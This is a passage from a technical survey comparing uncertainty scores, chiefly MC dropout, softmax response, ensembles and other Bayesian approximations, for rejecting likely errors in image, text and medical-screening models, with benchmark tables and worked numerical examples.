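FD-Shifts reports similar results on a smaller scale. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with images from TinyImageNet, AURC times 1,000 (lower is better) was 321 for softmax response, 318 for the largest averaged probability and 302 for mutual information. The largest raw output of one ordinary pass did better, at 270. But it was poor at finding ordinary errors, with 90.2 on iWildCam test images against 62.3 for softmax response.

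Differences in accuracy also distort some of the comparisons on unknown classes. In one test, Jaeger and colleagues trained networks on a random 60% of the SVHN digits and treated the other digits as unknown. AURC times 1,000, where lower is better, was 132 for softmax response and 164 for the largest averaged probability from MC dropout, although failure AUROC was slightly better with dropout, at 94.6 against 93.9. Accuracy accounts for the whole difference in AURC. The network classified 58.7% of images correctly in the softmax runs and 53.0% in the dropout runs, presumably because the runs held out different digits. At those accuracies, a perfect ranking would have scored 100 and 134.

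Whether better detection of unknown classes justifies a worse ranking of ordinary errors depends on how common unknown images are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 images show unknown objects. At 73.4% accuracy, VGG-16 misclassifies about 253 of the other 950, so ordinary errors outnumber unknown images by five to one. Overall failure AUROC is the average over both groups, weighted by their size. AUROC on the unknown images would therefore have to rise by about nine points to offset the 1.7 points that VGG-16 lost on ordinary errors. If unknown images were as common as ordinary errors, a rise of 1.7 points would be enough.

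The later image studies by Zeevi and colleagues and by Hofman and colleagues, described earlier, do not settle whether dropout beats softmax response. A test that could settle this would use one set of trained networks and apply every score to the same predictions. It would compare softmax response and entropy from a standard pass with the same two scores computed from the average of the dropout passes.

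## Text classifiers and language models

Results on text resemble those on images. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups fine-tuned transformers with roughly a hundred million weights, such as BERT, on specific tasks and tested whether dropout passes could detect the models' errors. Averaging the passes usually helped, the variance was unreliable, and the size of the gain depended heavily on how good the baseline was.

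### Questions from unfamiliar sources

The clearest evidence for dropout comes from question answering. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a span of words in a Wikipedia passage. Because users ask questions that developers did not plan for, they tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other sources, such as news articles or trivia. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the source.

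Every method kept the answer from the ordinary pass, so the scores differ only in how they rank the same errors.

| Score | AURC × 100 | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Averaged probability, 30 passes | 18.4 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Variance, 30 passes | 28.1 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Trained calibrator, one pass | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
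| Trained calibrator with dropout features | 17.3 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At a required accuracy of 80%, averaging 30 dropout passes let the system answer about 740 more of the 8,000 questions than softmax response did, which closed roughly a third of the gap to a perfect ranking. Using the variance of the same passes as the score halved the coverage. This is probably because the variance score works poorly with many classes. Every span in the passage is a candidate answer, and a 100-word passage has 5,050 spans.

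Softmax response did poorly because the same value corresponded to different accuracies on different sources. At a softmax response of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on questions from the other sources. Averaging the probabilities presumably lowers the scores of unfamiliar questions more than those of familiar ones, although Kamath and colleagues did not test this directly.

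The calibrator in the table is a random forest that predicts whether BERT's answer is correct from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five largest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a foreign source other than the one in the test. With one pass per question, it did almost as well as 30 dropout passes, so a developer with a few thousand labelled examples can get much of the benefit with less computation. Adding dropout features raised the calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy by another 3.9 points.

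### Six training sets and three kinds of test

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, ran a broader comparison with 17 datasets. They fine-tuned BERT on six of them. On QQP and MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and on SQuAD it extracts an answer span. On SNLI, MNLI and DNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test data came from the training source, from other sources, or from adversarial sets built to mislead a classifier. The table gives AURC times 100 for softmax response (one pass) and MC dropout.

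| Training set | Same source, 1 pass | Same source, 10 passes | Same source, 30 passes | Other sources, 1 pass | Other sources, 30 passes | Adversarial, 1 pass | Adversarial, 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.80 | 31.7 | 23.6 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| MRPC | 6.13 | 5.48 | 5.35 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 63.9 | 65.6 |
| SQuAD | 6.71 | 6.06 | 6.00 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| SNLI | 2.78 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 32.4 | 32.5 |
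| MNLI | 5.47 | 5.07 | 4.92 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| DNLI | 7.36 | 7.17 | 6.69 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 53.2 |

On data from the training source, 30 passes lowered AURC on all six sets, by 9% to 13%. Varshney and colleagues call the improvement slight because it is small in absolute terms, averaging 0.28 points on the three inference datasets with ten passes and 0.51 with 30. Ten passes gave more than 70% of the gain from 30 on every set except DNLI. Varshney and colleagues attribute the further gain from 30 passes to a more accurate combined prediction, so part of the improvement probably comes from fewer errors, as it did for images.

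On other sources, AURC fell by 26% for QQP and by 5% to 6% for MRPC and SQuAD, but it barely changed on the inference datasets, where it was 0.08 points worse on average.

On the adversarial sets, dropout usually made results worse. The sets for QQP and MRPC contain pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. On a two-class task, an AURC of 61 means that the answers, averaged over all coverages, were less accurate than random guessing. Dropout cannot correct an error that every thinned copy of the network makes. Varshney and colleagues explain that each stochastic pass was inaccurate, so combining the passes made the confidence estimates worse.

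On DNLI, the predicted label was a much simpler source of information than dropout and worked better. BERT was right for 94% of its "entailment" predictions and 91% of its "contradiction" predictions, but only 76% of its "neutral" ones. A random forest that used the predicted label, the probabilities and sentence lengths reached an AURC of 3.88, against 6.69 for 30 dropout passes. Fumera and colleagues' class-specific thresholds use the same kind of difference between classes. The forest needed labelled held-out data and did not help on every dataset.

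### Conflicting results for variance

Two studies of error detection in text classifiers reached opposite conclusions about dropout variance. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, tested it on two sizes of BERT, on ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and on an older recurrent network. They ran ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.01 and kept the predictions fixed. Softmax response had the lower (better) AURC in 15 of 16 comparisons. Compared with softmax response, variance raised AURC by 13% to 38% for the smaller BERT and nearly tripled it for ALBERT on MRPC.

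Variance came closer to softmax response with more passes, but needed at least 20 to match it. Higher dropout rates made variance perform worse. Sampling noise explains some of the gap, since a variance estimated from ten passes has a relative error of about 47% even under favourable assumptions. At a rate of 0.01, each mask also switches off only about eight of the 768 units in a BERT layer, so a few unlucky draws can dominate the estimate. Xin and colleagues did not test the averaged probability, so their result is evidence against variance from few passes, not against dropout in general.

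In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) found that variance worked well. They ran the newer transformers ELECTRA and DeBERTa for 20 passes, with every dropout layer active at a rate of 0.1. They tested classification on MRPC, SST-2 (film-review sentiment) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They also tested named-entity recognition, which labels each word as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, or as no name.

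The table gives AURC for ELECTRA, with the standard deviation over six training runs. The values are comparable only within a column.

| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | Names, by word | Names, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 22.3 ± 8.1 | 17.9 ± 3.8 | 49.5 ± 3.7 | 6.1 ± 0.6 | 18.8 ± 3.4 |
| Averaged probability | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 43.0 ± 6.0 | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 15.8 ± 3.3 |
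| Variance (mean over classes) | 14.0 ± 1.2 | 12.9 ± 1.9 | 44.4 ± 4.9 | 6.3 ± 1.7 | 16.1 ± 3.8 |
| Mutual information | 14.2 ± 1.0 | 13.0 ± 1.9 | 45.1 ± 4.9 | 6.4 ± 1.9 | 16.3 ± 4.0 |
| Softmax response, regularised training | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 14.6 ± 2.1 | 57.0 ± 9.7 | 6.8 ± 1.4 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| Distance to nearest class | 13.4 ± 1.3 | 11.8 ± 1.3 | 40.1 ± 3.6 | 7.2 ± 1.3 | 17.3 ± 3.6 |

The averaged probability lowered AURC by 13% to 36% on the classification tasks. All three dropout scores performed about equally well there, as expected with two classes. DeBERTa gave similar gains of 14% to 24%.

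The methods in the last two rows need only one ordinary pass. The regularised network was trained with an extra penalty, proposed by Xin and colleagues, that applies whenever a wrong training prediction gets a higher confidence than a correct one. This closed nearly all of the gap on MRPC and most of it on SST-2, but made results on the other tasks worse. The distance score measures how far the network's internal representation of a text lies from the centre of the nearest class. It was used with a small change to the classification layer during training, and it matched or beat dropout on all three classification tasks.

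The conflict over MRPC remains partly unexplained. The dropout rate cannot be the reason, since Xin and colleagues found that 0.1 did worse than 0.01. The reason may be training, because the ELECTRA networks went through the 3,700 MRPC training pairs 12 times, which can push softmax values so close to 1 that they no longer rank predictions reliably. Softmax response also varied widely between runs and improved under the penalty, and both results suggest that ordinary training left the baseline weak.

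The practical gain is also smaller than the AURC figures suggest. If a system rejects 20% of the MRPC pairs and people label those correctly, overall accuracy is 96.0% with dropout variance on a regularised network, compared with 94.7% with softmax response. The difference is five pairs on a test set of about 400.

### Which layers have to vary

Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues had already found in *How Certain is Your Transformer?* (2021) that dropout improved the detection of likely errors in transformers. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that in that work, standard MC dropout beat softmax response only when every dropout layer was active. This agrees with the null result of Holm and colleagues, who sampled only the last layer. The cached version of MC dropout, which takes less compute, therefore seems to lose the benefit on text.

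Shelmanov and colleagues tried to recover it by choosing better masks for the last layer. Ordinary dropout ignores the fact that many units carry nearly the same information, so removing one of them changes little. Their method uses a determinantal point process, a distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items. If $C$ is the matrix of correlations between units, the probability of keeping exactly the set $S$ is

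$$P(S) = \frac{\det(C_S)}{\det(C + I)},$$

where $C_S$ contains only the rows and columns of the units in $S$. For two units with a correlation of 0.9, the determinant is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ if both stay and 1 for each of the other three sets. The mask therefore keeps both units only 6% of the time, compared with 25% for independent units at a rate of 0.5. The passes rely on different information more often, which should make their disagreement more revealing.

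Sampling this way adds less than 0.5% of the overhead of full MC dropout. Vazhentsev and colleagues made the masks even more diverse, but the averaged probability gave ELECTRA an AURC of 21.8 on MRPC and 17.6 on SST-2, hardly better than softmax response at 22.3 and 17.9. Variance did somewhat better on SST-2, at 16.7. These differences are well within the variation between training runs.

### From one label to a sequence

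Many language systems produce a sequence rather than a single label, so the scores for its parts have to be combined into one number. The named-entity results show that this step matters. ELECTRA's dropout passes were no better than softmax response at the word level, but the averaged probability lowered AURC by 16% at the sentence level.

Vazhentsev and colleagues counted a sentence as wrong if any of its words had the wrong label, and added up the words' uncertainties. If each word's uncertainty is one minus its top probability $p_j$, the sum has a useful interpretation:

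$$P(\text{at least one error}) \le \sum_j (1 - p_j).$$

The right side is the expected number of wrong labels. For ten words, each with a 0.99 probability of a correct label, it is 0.10, close to the 0.096 probability of at least one error if errors are independent. A long sentence gets a higher sum because it has more words that could be mislabeled.

For generated text, the network assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it, and the probability of the whole answer is their product. This makes long answers look doubtful. Three tokens at 0.9 have a product of 0.73, while twenty tokens at 0.95 have a product of 0.36. The geometric mean over tokens removes the effect of length but can hide a decisive mistake. If a twenty-token sentence contains one date with a probability of 0.3 and every other token has a probability of 1, its geometric mean is 0.94,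 higher than the three-token answer's 0.9. The lowest token probability would reveal the doubtful date, but it would also be low for unusual wording that doesn't affect the meaning.

With MC dropout, the probability of a multi-token answer depends on the order of multiplying and averaging. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and one dropout mask gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 while another gives 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying within each pass and then averaging gives $(0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53$. Averaging each token first and then multiplying gives $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. The Bayesian average requires the first calculation, because one setting of the weights has to produce the whole answer. Software that draws a new mask for every token computes the second on average.

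The passes must also score the same text. If each pass generates its own answer, the probabilities belong to different strings, and averaging them is meaningless. One fix is to generate a single answer with dropout turned off, then compute its probability under each dropout mask.

In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, Zablotskaia et al. (2023) found that probabilistic methods improved generated summaries and models' ability to withhold poor ones, but that MC dropout and ensembles of separately trained networks had notable failure patterns. They advise choosing the method to suit the data.

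### Large models and Bayesian adapters

The text experiments above used models that had dropout from the start, but many larger language models are trained without it. A model trained on most of its text only once has little chance to memorise it, so it needs dropout less. Google, for example, trained PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights, without dropout and used dropout only in later fine-tuning. Developers of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 publish few such details.

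Ledda et al. and Zeevi et al. studied dropout injection, which means switching dropout on in a model trained without it. They used much smaller networks, and accuracy held up only at low dropout rates. The gains for BERT and ELECTRA are therefore weak evidence about how dropout would affect a large model trained without it.

Fine-tuning offers another place for randomness. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves a model's weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

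$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so the adapter has only 65,536 weights. Developers often apply dropout to the adapter's input during fine-tuning, and MC dropout can then sample the adapter alone. The spread across passes covers only what fine-tuning added, and every pass includes any false fact the original model learned.

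The small number of weights also makes other Bayesian approximations affordable. Three versions differ in where the spread comes from:

- Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the adapter as usual and then applied a Laplace approximation to it, deriving the Gaussian's width from the curvature of the loss.
- Wang and colleagues (2024) used variational inference, which learns a mean and a variance for the adapter's weights during fine-tuning.
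- Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed a training-free version. It keeps an adapter that someone has already trained as the mean, and searches for the largest variance that does not noticeably harm performance on a small set of examples.

All three report better calibration than the ordinary fine-tuned adapter, mostly on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Their main measures are accuracy, calibration error and the probability given to the correct answers. Such gains need not improve rejection. MacKay's formula shows why for a question with two possible answers, where $m$ is the mean gap between their raw outputs and $s^2$ is its variance over the sampled weights:

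| Question | Mean gap $m$ | One pass | Same variance ($s^2 = 5$ for both) | Different variance ($s^2 = 20$ and $1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

If two questions have equal variances, both confidences fall, which corrects an overconfident model but leaves their order unchanged. The order changes only if one question's variance is much larger than the other's, and the change is useful only if questions with higher variance are wrong more often. The training-free search sets one overall width, which controls how far all the confidences fall. The trained adapter and the model's response to each input mainly determine which questions have the highest variance.

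Temperature scaling can also correct overconfidence, and with two possible answers it never changes how examples rank by confidence. A Bayesian adapter would have to beat a temperature-scaled ordinary adapter on AURC, with both scoring the same answers, to show that sampling its weights ranks errors better.

### Sampling answers instead of weights

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question without any change to its weights. The disagreement among ten such answers, for example, can serve as a rejection score.

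Different wordings of the same answer can raise the entropy. Suppose ten answers about the capital of France contain "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. Treated as strings, the answers have an entropy of 1.28 nats, although nine of the ten agree. For another question, five answers are "1912" and five are "1915". Their entropy is 0.69 nats, so a system that rejects by this score would abstain on the Paris question first.

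Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to fix this. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares of answers in each group.

The Paris answers now form groups of nine and one, with an entropy of 0.33, while the entropy of the dates stays at 0.69. Kuhn and colleagues reported that semantic entropy predicted errors in question answering better than earlier measures, including the entropy of the strings.

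Sampling repeated answers resembles MC dropout, but the weights stay fixed, so the spread reflects only how uncertain one network is. If the output is a single class label, the answer frequencies approach the softmax probabilities as more answers are drawn, so the method adds nothing to softmax response. It helps with longer text because it adds up the probability of all the ways to express one meaning, which no single pass does.

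Two questions about the capitals of Australia's neighbouring countries show what each kind of sampling can detect. For the first, every dropout mask gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and a rival 0.3. For the second, 70% of the masks give one answer a probability of 1, the other 30% give the rival a probability of 1, and the ordinary network gives the same output as the majority.

| Question | Expected error | Entropy of answers, fixed weights | Predictive entropy over masks | Mutual information over masks |
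|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mask is unsure | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| The masks disagree | 0.3 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

If the masks represent a reasonable belief about the weights, each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. Predictive entropy over the masks flags both questions, while sampling answers from the ordinary network misses the second and mutual information misses the first. A system may be able to combine the two methods by drawing a new mask for each sampled answer and grouping the answers by meaning.

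The choice of method often depends on access to the model. As Kamath and colleagues noted, dropout requires a model's internals, while softmax response needs only the probabilities it returns. Some commercial interfaces return only text, but sampling answers still works with them. Sampling requires one generation per sample, plus comparisons of the answers' meanings, and its results depend on the sampling temperature, which divides the raw outputs before each draw. At a temperature near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so the entropy is close to zero whether the answer is right or wrong. At any temperature, a model that keeps repeating the same mistake gets the same low entropy as one that repeats the correct answer.

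## Other Bayesian approximations compared

The rejection scores work with any method of drawing plausible networks, not just dropout masks. Variational networks, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and Markov chain sampling also draw weights from an approximate posterior, and each draw gives one prediction to average. Researchers usually compare these methods with a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

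### Four ways to draw weights

A variational network stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight instead of a single value. At each training step it draws a value for every weight, computes the classification loss, and adjusts the means and standard deviations. A penalty for divergence from the prior stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. At test time, it draws new weights for each pass.

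Networks trained this way tend to underfit, so Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, first trained ordinary networks on the CIFAR images for 300 epochs. They then used the resulting weights as the means and trained for another 100 epochs. They also multiplied the penalty, except for the part that equals weight decay, by 0.0001 or 0.00001, so the prior had little influence on the standard deviations.

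The Laplace approximation measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around each weight of a trained network. It then centres a Gaussian distribution on the trained weights, making it narrower where the loss curves more sharply. For example, if the loss summed over the training set rises as $200(w - 0.8)^2$ around a trained weight of 0.8, the curvature is 400 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$.

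A complete Gaussian would also need the curvature for every pair of weights, which is more than $10^{14}$ numbers for a network with eleven million weights. A common shortcut, K-FAC, keeps two small matrices per layer instead. Ashukha and colleagues had to rescale its noise by a constant chosen on held-out images. The best constant was between 0.02 and 0.48 on CIFAR and 6.8 on ImageNet, so the curvature alone did not give a usable width for the Gaussian.

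Another shortcut is to apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites Daxberger and colleagues (2021) as showing that this adds very little computation to a standard forward pass. It also cites Erick and colleagues (2025), who found that randomness in the last layer alone gave competitive uncertainty estimates on medical images. For dropout on text, however, sampling only the last layer seemed to lose the benefit.

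SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. After ordinary training, it continues training at a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around a good solution, and records them at intervals. If one weight takes the values 0.76, 0.83, 0.79 and 0.82, SWAG gives it a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. It also stores recent deviations from the mean, 20 in the experiments of Ashukha and colleagues, to capture how weights vary together. Sampling from the fitted Gaussian gives new networks.

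Markov chain sampling needs no fitted distribution. It adds random noise to each training step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon\,\nabla U(w) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\eta,$$

where $U(w)$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior, $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise. With small enough steps and enough time, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability, and the saved weights are samples. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the chain can stay near one solution for a long time. The cyclical version that Ashukha and colleagues tested raises the learning rate sharply every 50 epochs to move the weights elsewhere, lowers it again, adds noise for three epochs and saves three sets of weights.

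The table gives the approximate costs of 100 samples under their CIFAR settings.

| Method | Training | Memory, in copies of the weights | Passes per test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1 run, up to 400 epochs | 1 | 100 |
| Variational | 300 + 100 epochs | 2 | 100 |
| Laplace (K-FAC) | 1 run, then the curvature and a search for the noise scale | 1, plus two matrices per layer | 100 |
| SWAG | 1 run plus extra epochs | about 22 | 100 |
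| Cyclical Markov chain | about 1,700 epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Deep ensemble | 100 runs, at least 30,000 epochs | 100 | 100 |

All the methods need one pass per sample unless they confine the randomness to the last layers. Using more training compute is therefore worthwhile only if it makes each sample more useful.

### How many separate networks each method is worth

Ashukha and colleagues rated each method by the number of separately trained networks an ensemble would need to perform equally well, which they call the method's deep ensemble equivalent. They measured performance by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the true class, after temperature scaling. For this comparison, they trained 128 networks of each architecture on each CIFAR dataset.

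The table shows their results for a WideResNet, a large convolutional network. The error rates are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Error, 1 sample | Error, 10 samples | Error, 100 samples | Equivalent networks, CIFAR-10 | Equivalent networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 3.70% | – | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MC dropout | 3.88% | 3.63% | 3.64% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Variational | 5.61% | 3.94% | 3.64% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
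| Laplace (K-FAC) | 4.03% | 3.88% | 3.83% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| SWAG | 4.98% | 3.34% | 3.28% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Cyclical Markov chain | 4.78% | 3.63% | 3.19% | 4.1 | 18.8 |

One hundred dropout passes performed worse than two separately trained networks. Five separately trained networks had an error rate of 3.11%, lower than 100 samples from any method in the table. On VGG-16, MC dropout was equivalent to 1.1 separately trained networks on both datasets, as was one ordinary pass on CIFAR-10. The VGG networks had only two dropout layers, both near the end, because Ashukha and colleagues found that adding more made the network worse, with or without sampling at test time.

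Their explanation is that training from a new random start usually ends in a different solution, which makes different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. Dropout, variational networks and the Laplace approximation all sample around one solution, and their samples tend to repeat its mistakes. The cyclical Markov chain moves between solutions, which may be why its score keeps rising with more samples on most of the networks.

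Temperature scaling, which fits one constant after training, removed much of the apparent advantage of the Bayesian methods. Before scaling, several of them had a better log-likelihood than a single ordinary network. After scaling, the ordinary network matched dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation in most cases on the residual networks (the WideResNet and two ResNets).

These scores are only indirect evidence about catching errors. Log-likelihood after temperature scaling had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so a low ensemble equivalent mainly shows that a method makes about as many errors as one network. A perfect ranking can also add very little to log-likelihood. In the earlier example, where correct predictions get a confidence of 0.99 and wrong ones 0.98, log-likelihood after temperature scaling would be hardly better than if every prediction had the same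 confidence. Ashukha and colleagues reject failure AUROC for comparing different models, for the same reason as Jaeger and colleagues, and consider accuracy at a fixed share of rejected inputs more meaningful.

The same study also tested test-time augmentation, which runs the network on randomly cropped or flipped copies of the image and averages the results. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 100 dropout passes gave an error rate of 5.79%, against 5.83% for one ordinary pass. A hundred augmented passes gave 5.19% without dropout and 5.21% with it. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's error fell from 23.86% to 21.06% with 50 augmented copies, and adding variational or Laplace sampling changed that by no more than 0.04 points. A fair test of MC dropout as a rejection score would therefore include augmented passes as a baseline, since they need no change to the network and take the same computation.

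### Referring uncertain eye scans to a doctor

Medical screening gives a direct test of rejection because a doctor can examine the cases that the system declines. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They used 35,126 photographs of the back of the eye from a Kaggle competition and applied dropout at a rate of 0.2 after each convolutional layer. They averaged the network's outputs over the stochastic passes to get the probability of disease and used the standard deviation as the rejection score.

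On the 53,576 test photographs, the network was about 87% accurate at detecting mild or worse disease. When it referred the 20% of photographs with the highest standard deviation, its accuracy on the rest was at least 90%. The network made roughly 7,000 errors in total. The referred photographs contained at least about 2,700 of these, compared with about 1,400 expected in a random 20%.

Leibig and colleagues also measured the diagnostic AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. They repeated the test on Messidor, a collection of 1,200 images that they had not used in training.

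| Test images and task | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild disease or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate disease or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, mild disease or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate disease or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The gains carried over to the new collection. Reportedly, referral based on the ordinary network output did not improve performance consistently, and a Gaussian process was not competitive.

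That comparison with the ordinary output used the diagnostic AUC, which can fall while the error rate improves. Suppose the disease probabilities are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1 for three diseased scans and 0.55, 0.2 and 0.05 for three healthy ones. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the six predictions are wrong, and the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Softmax response refers the scans at 0.55 and 0.6 first. One of the remaining four predictions is wrong, so the error rate drops from 33% to 25%, but the AUC also drops, to 0.75. The comparison therefore does not show that softmax response was worse at reducing errors.

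Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) ran a better-controlled comparison in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They trained nine networks per method on the same Kaggle photographs, each with about 2.5 million parameters. The variational networks store two numbers per weight, so they needed fewer channels to stay at that size. MC dropout averaged 100 passes and referred the scans with the highest predictive entropy. The baseline used the same trained weights in one ordinary pass and referred scans with an output close to 0.5. With two classes, ranking scans by entropy is equivalent to ranking them by closeness to 0.5, so the two methods differed only in the 100 passes.

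On photographs from the training source, MC dropout, the variational networks and the deep ensemble all had higher accuracy and diagnostic AUC than the ordinary pass when they referred uncertain cases. An ensemble of several MC dropout networks did best at every referral rate. Filos and colleagues attribute the gap to epistemic uncertainty, which a single pass does not measure. Some of the gap may come from averaging, which makes predictions more accurate, as in the image benchmarks.

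They then tested the networks on photographs from India, taken with different equipment and from a different population. MC dropout and the variational networks, which both sample around a single solution, lost performance there, while the ensemble of dropout networks remained the best. Training several networks therefore protected against the shift. The loss of performance contrasts with the success of Leibig and colleagues on Messidor, which may differ less from the Kaggle photographs.

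The loss weighting used in training complicates the accuracy results. Only 19.6% of the training scans showed the disease, so Filos and colleagues weighted the loss to make both classes count equally. A network that fits such a loss well overstates the probability of disease. An output of 0.6 corresponds to a true probability of about 27%, so the prediction "diseased" is wrong about 73% of the time. An output of 0.4 corresponds to about 14%, so "healthy" is wrong about 14% of the time. Yet entropy gives both outputs the same score. Separate thresholds for the two classes, as Fumera and colleagues proposed, would suit such a network better and might help the ordinary pass as much as the sampled ones.

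### Singular-value ensembles

Work in 2026 has tried to get the diversity of an ensemble without storing several networks. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, start from one large pretrained network. Singular value decomposition splits each of its weight matrices into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. All members of the ensemble share the directions, and each learns its own strengths:

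1. Decompose every weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ and freeze $U$ and $V$.
2. Give each member its own copy of the strengths $\Sigma$, altered at random by about 1%.
3. Train the members together on the new task.
4. Average their predictions.

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights but only 768 singular values. Each ensemble member adds its own singular values instead of a full set of weights, so eight BERT members need 1% more parameters than one network, while a deep ensemble of eight needs 700% more. The method saves little computation at test time, because every member needs its own forward pass. Turkoglu and colleagues measured 21.9 milliseconds per input for their method and about 25 for eight separate networks.

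One study compared rejection scores on CIFAR-100 using four-member ensembles, then tested how well the scores separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, whose classes the networks had not learned.

| Measure | Score | Deep ensemble | Singular-value ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | Largest averaged probability | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| AURC (lower is better) | Mutual information | 0.034 | 0.035 |
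| Accuracy at 80% coverage | Largest averaged probability | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | Mutual information | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images | Predictive entropy | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images | Mutual information | 82.5 | 82.7 |

Ranking by mutual information raised AURC by about a fifth for both ensembles. At 80% coverage, it left about 144 more errors among the 8,000 answered images. Decision theory predicts this outcome, which agrees with the results for dropout on CIFAR-100 in FD-Shifts.

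Turkoglu and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that mutual information is the more informative score for unfamiliar images. Mutual information was 0.6 points better than entropy for the deep ensemble but 1.2 points worse for their own method. The table reports a single training run, so differences of this size could easily reverse in another. The gap in AURC is larger and appears in both ensembles, which makes it more credible. The table has no row for a single ordinary network, so it does not show what either ensemble gained over softmax response.

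On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the average disagreement between members, measured by mutual information, was 0.110 for the deep ensemble and 0.007 for the singular-value ensemble, yet the two ranked errors almost equally well. So a method can understate epistemic uncertainty by a factor of sixteen and still reject the right inputs.

MC dropout did badly in their other experiments, which used ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.05. It was less accurate than one ordinary fine-tuned network on all four image datasets, for example 78.6% against 82.1% on CIFAR-100 and 76.6% against 86.3% on photographs of flowers. On pictures of pets, where training lasted only about 200 steps, its accuracy was 25.9% against 81.4%. With BERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2, accuracy was 84.9% with MC dropout and 92.5% without.

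Losses this large are surprising at such a low dropout rate. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 in every dropout layer of similar language networks and found better rejection on the same sentences. The training settings may have been poorly suited to dropout, so these results are weak evidence against it in general. They do confirm that adding dropout to a pretrained network can be harmful, as earlier dropout injection experiments found.

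### Whether a closer posterior rejects better

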